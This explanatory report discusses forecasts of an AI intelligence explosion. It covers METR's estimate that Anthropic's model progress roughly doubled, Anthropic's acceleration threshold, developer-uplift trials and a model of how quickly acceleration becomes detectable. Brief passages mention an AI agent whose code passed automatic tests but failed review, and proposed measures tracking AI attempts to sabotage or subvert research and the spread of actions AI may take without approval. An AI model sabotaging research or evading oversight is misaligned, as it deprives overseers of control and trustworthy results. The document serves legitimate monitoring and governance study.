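Averaging Clark's 60 percent and Erdil's 20 percent would be meaningless, because they are probabilities of different events. Clark's is the chance that AI will be able to train its successor by the end of 2028, and Erdil's is the chance of an intelligence explosion by his own deadline. They could both be right. If AI has a 60 percent chance of reaching Clark's milestone, and then a one in three chance of causing an explosion by Erdil's deadline, the chance of an explosion is 20 percent.

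Some forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes this assumption when he gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Someone who agreed with him but saw a 40 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent superintelligence in that year would give an overall chance of 20 percent.

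The forecasts aren't independent either. Patel and the AI Futures Project both relied heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project helped Patel research and write the November essay. If METR overestimated Anthropic's speed-up, both forecasts are probably too early, and averaging them would not remove the error.

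## What measurements could show that an explosion has begun

The forecasts of November 2026 relied heavily on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Similar measurements could also help people recognise an intelligence explosion that had already begun. They would need to measure how much of the research AI does, how much that speeds up the research, and whether each gain in AI makes the next one come sooner.

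Only the answer about successive gains separates an explosion from a one-time speed-up, and it is the hardest to get.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 5 points a quarter on some index of ability, then gained 40 points in a year, twice the old rate. The gains may have been steady at 10 points a quarter, or they may have accelerated, with quarterly gains of 7, 9, 11 and 13. If those patterns continue, the models will gain 40 points next year in the steady case and 72 in the accelerating one. Even acceleration would not show that AI was the cause, because the company might have been hiring faster or buying more chips.

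### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed measurement so far. METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models and learned when most employees got access to each one. METR did not ask to try those models itself.

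The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
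| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 times |

Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to the uncertainty than the narrower one. The figure is lower when all developers are included, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

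The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that one could argue from public models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that much harder to argue, and including the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

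METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. That share is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

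Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted could help other developers go faster. It includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need much of this to judge whether gains are feeding further gains. Even seeing it might not settle the question, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities research.

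So the assessment is decent evidence that research at Anthropic got faster, and weaker evidence about how much of the speedup AI caused. It doesn't establish that the pace is still rising, because a doubled average fits both patterns in the quarterly example. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but this is a forecast, not a measurement.

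Public benchmarks also leave open whether progress will keep accelerating. Epoch AI tested four measures and found that three had sped up. A pair of straight lines fit those three best, one for models that reason at length and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. Each straight line represents a steady pace, but several curves that keep getting steeper also fit individual measures well.

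### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, lists its two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research is a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to growth in computing power or other inputs.

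Brinsa reports that in its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in the private version.

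METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this nearly four months later.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

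The policy allows this because an expected doubling is enough to cross its threshold. Including expectations is sensible, since a company that waited for proof would probably act too late. But it means that Anthropic's statement does not independently confirm METR's estimate. The two also use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping a little and Anthropic may have been unusually slow. A company could cross the threshold through a one-time doubling even if no explosion were under way.

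### Why staff report more than trials find

Estimates of how much AI helps individual people vary even more. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers working on real tasks from their own projects, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20 percent of their time. METR (2025) also gave a small set of the tasks to an AI agent, whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

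That result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. METR's follow-up, planned with around 40 developers (METR 2025), found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. But METR (2026) explains that the trial had a selection problem, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and so stayed out or held back tasks. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

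Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI makes five of them four times as fast but doesn't help with the rest. All ten would take 6.25 hours with AI, so the true uplift is 1.6. If the developer keeps the five tasks where AI helps out of the trial, to avoid having to do them by hand, the trial will show no uplift.

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects. In informal emoji polls on the company's internal chat in October 2026, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

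Part of the gap between 1.2 and 12 is real, because the staff were using a newer and better model and could choose work that suited it. But people answering polls can also count work they would never have done by hand. Suppose a researcher uses AI to run ten experiments in two days, and each would have taken a day without it. That feels like a fivefold speed-up. If only three of them were worth a day's work, the researcher has saved one day, plus whatever the other seven were worth.

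Even an accurate figure of 12 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving 12 times as fast. Cotra estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work for AI progress to double:

1. AI gets better through improved software and through more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress, software progress has to triple to double the total.
2. Better software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, tripling software progress on the same chips takes nine times as much labour.
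3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour still.

Cotra's estimate of about 10 is close to the 12 in the polls, so the two figures are compatible, but this does little to confirm either. If labour had two thirds of the weight instead of half, the second step would require about 5 times as much labour instead of 9.

### Fourteen things to measure

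METR's assessment was a single investigation that depended on Anthropic's cooperation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that companies could track regularly, with a role for governments and outside researchers.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Who could help to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Companies, outside testers |
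| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Companies, outside researchers |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software improves | Companies, outside researchers |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Which teams AI speeds up | Companies, with outside survey designers |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who directs the research | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
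| How researchers spend their time | Whether people do research or check AI's work | Companies, with outside software |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether companies need fewer people | Companies, outsiders using public sources |
| Use of computing power by activity | How much goes to AI workers | Companies, governments, outsiders |
| Computing power's share of research spending | Whether chips are replacing staff | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |
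| Actions AI may take without approval | Where people have given up control | Companies |
| Tests in which AI tries to sabotage research | Whether monitoring would catch it | Companies |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much oversight AI needs | Companies, outside testers |
| Faults in AI's work, and when people found them | Whether review is keeping up | Companies |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert research | How often oversight is needed | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence |

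None of these measures is reliable alone. A fall in the number of researchers could indicate automation, but so could a rise, because AI can make each researcher more valuable until it replaces them. A count of subversion attempts leaves out the successful ones that nobody noticed. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. If AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while its work contained more faults, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

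Several of the measures concern human direction rather than speed. A list of the actions that AI may take without approval would show a gradual loss of control as the permissions accumulated. It is also among the easiest measures to compile, since companies already have to decide what their agents may do.

A single reading of any of the 14 measures can't show whether each gain brings the next one sooner. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score comes closest, if a company calculates it every few months. If that requirement halved in six months, then again in five, then again in four, while staff numbers and experiment budgets grew at their usual rates, that would be good evidence of feedback, particularly if AI's share of the work (26 percent at Anthropic in August) rose over the same period. But this measure alone can't identify the cause, and it misses improvements in what the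 best models can do regardless of cost.

### How soon could anyone tell?

Even with perfect measurements, an observer needs time to distinguish acceleration from luck. In the model that Li and colleagues use, improvements arrive at random, and the observer must decide whether their average rate stays constant or each one makes the next arrive sooner by a fixed factor. The observer decides once, after a preset number of improvements, and accepts a 5 percent chance of error in either case.

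With the inputs from the earlier example, where r is 1.39, the number of ideas needed depends on how much each one adds.

| Each idea raises capability by | Ideas needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10 percent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100 percent (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900 percent (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

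The time left is the time until capability becomes infinite in the model, so the last column is best read as a sign of how far the process has gone.

When each idea raises capability only slightly, an observer needs many more observations to detect an acceleration but can detect it while capability is still much lower. If each idea raises capability by 1 percent, then after 130 ideas capability is about 3.6 times its starting level, ideas arrive about two thirds faster than at first, and the observer has enough data to notice the change. If each idea doubles capability, then after nine ideas capability is 512 times its starting level and ideas arrive about 11 times as fast, but the observer has seen only nine waits between ideas, any of which could have been short by chance.

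For small ideas, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each idea. If ideas are an eighth as large, the observer needs four times as many, but at the same overall pace they arrive eight times as often. The decision therefore comes in about half the time.

Li and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by giving their observer information that real observers lack. The observer sees every useful idea as it arrives and knows the normal rate of arrival, how strong the acceleration would be, and that any acceleration would have started with the first idea.

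- **Visibility.** Outsiders see papers and model releases. One release can combine hundreds of ideas, some of them months old.
- **The normal rate.** If the observer has to estimate it, Li and colleagues suggest, without a proof, that the number of ideas needed rises by a factor of about 1.59. With 1 percent ideas, that means about 207 ideas instead of 130, and about seven and a half months left instead of ten.
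- **The strength of the acceleration.** It could be so weak that no fixed number of observations would reliably reveal it.
- **The starting date.** An observer who doesn't know when acceleration might begin has to keep testing, and each new test is another chance of a false alarm.

METR faced all four problems. Its baseline may have been unusually slow, its data were scores for whole models, and it had to choose October 2025 as the dividing line. Unlike the observer in the model, though, real investigators can ask why progress is speeding up. If interviews and internal records showed that a new model had shortened the work on its successor, that could be convincing evidence long before the dates of discoveries were.

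Publication delays also shorten the warning time. The public waited nearly four months to learn that Anthropic's July models might have crossed its threshold, and a delay of that length would use up more than a third of the ten months of warning in the best case. The government in the earlier example needed twelve months to prepare, so to be ready in time it would have to start before anyone could show statistically that an explosion had begun. This is true in every row of the table, even with perfect data and no delay.
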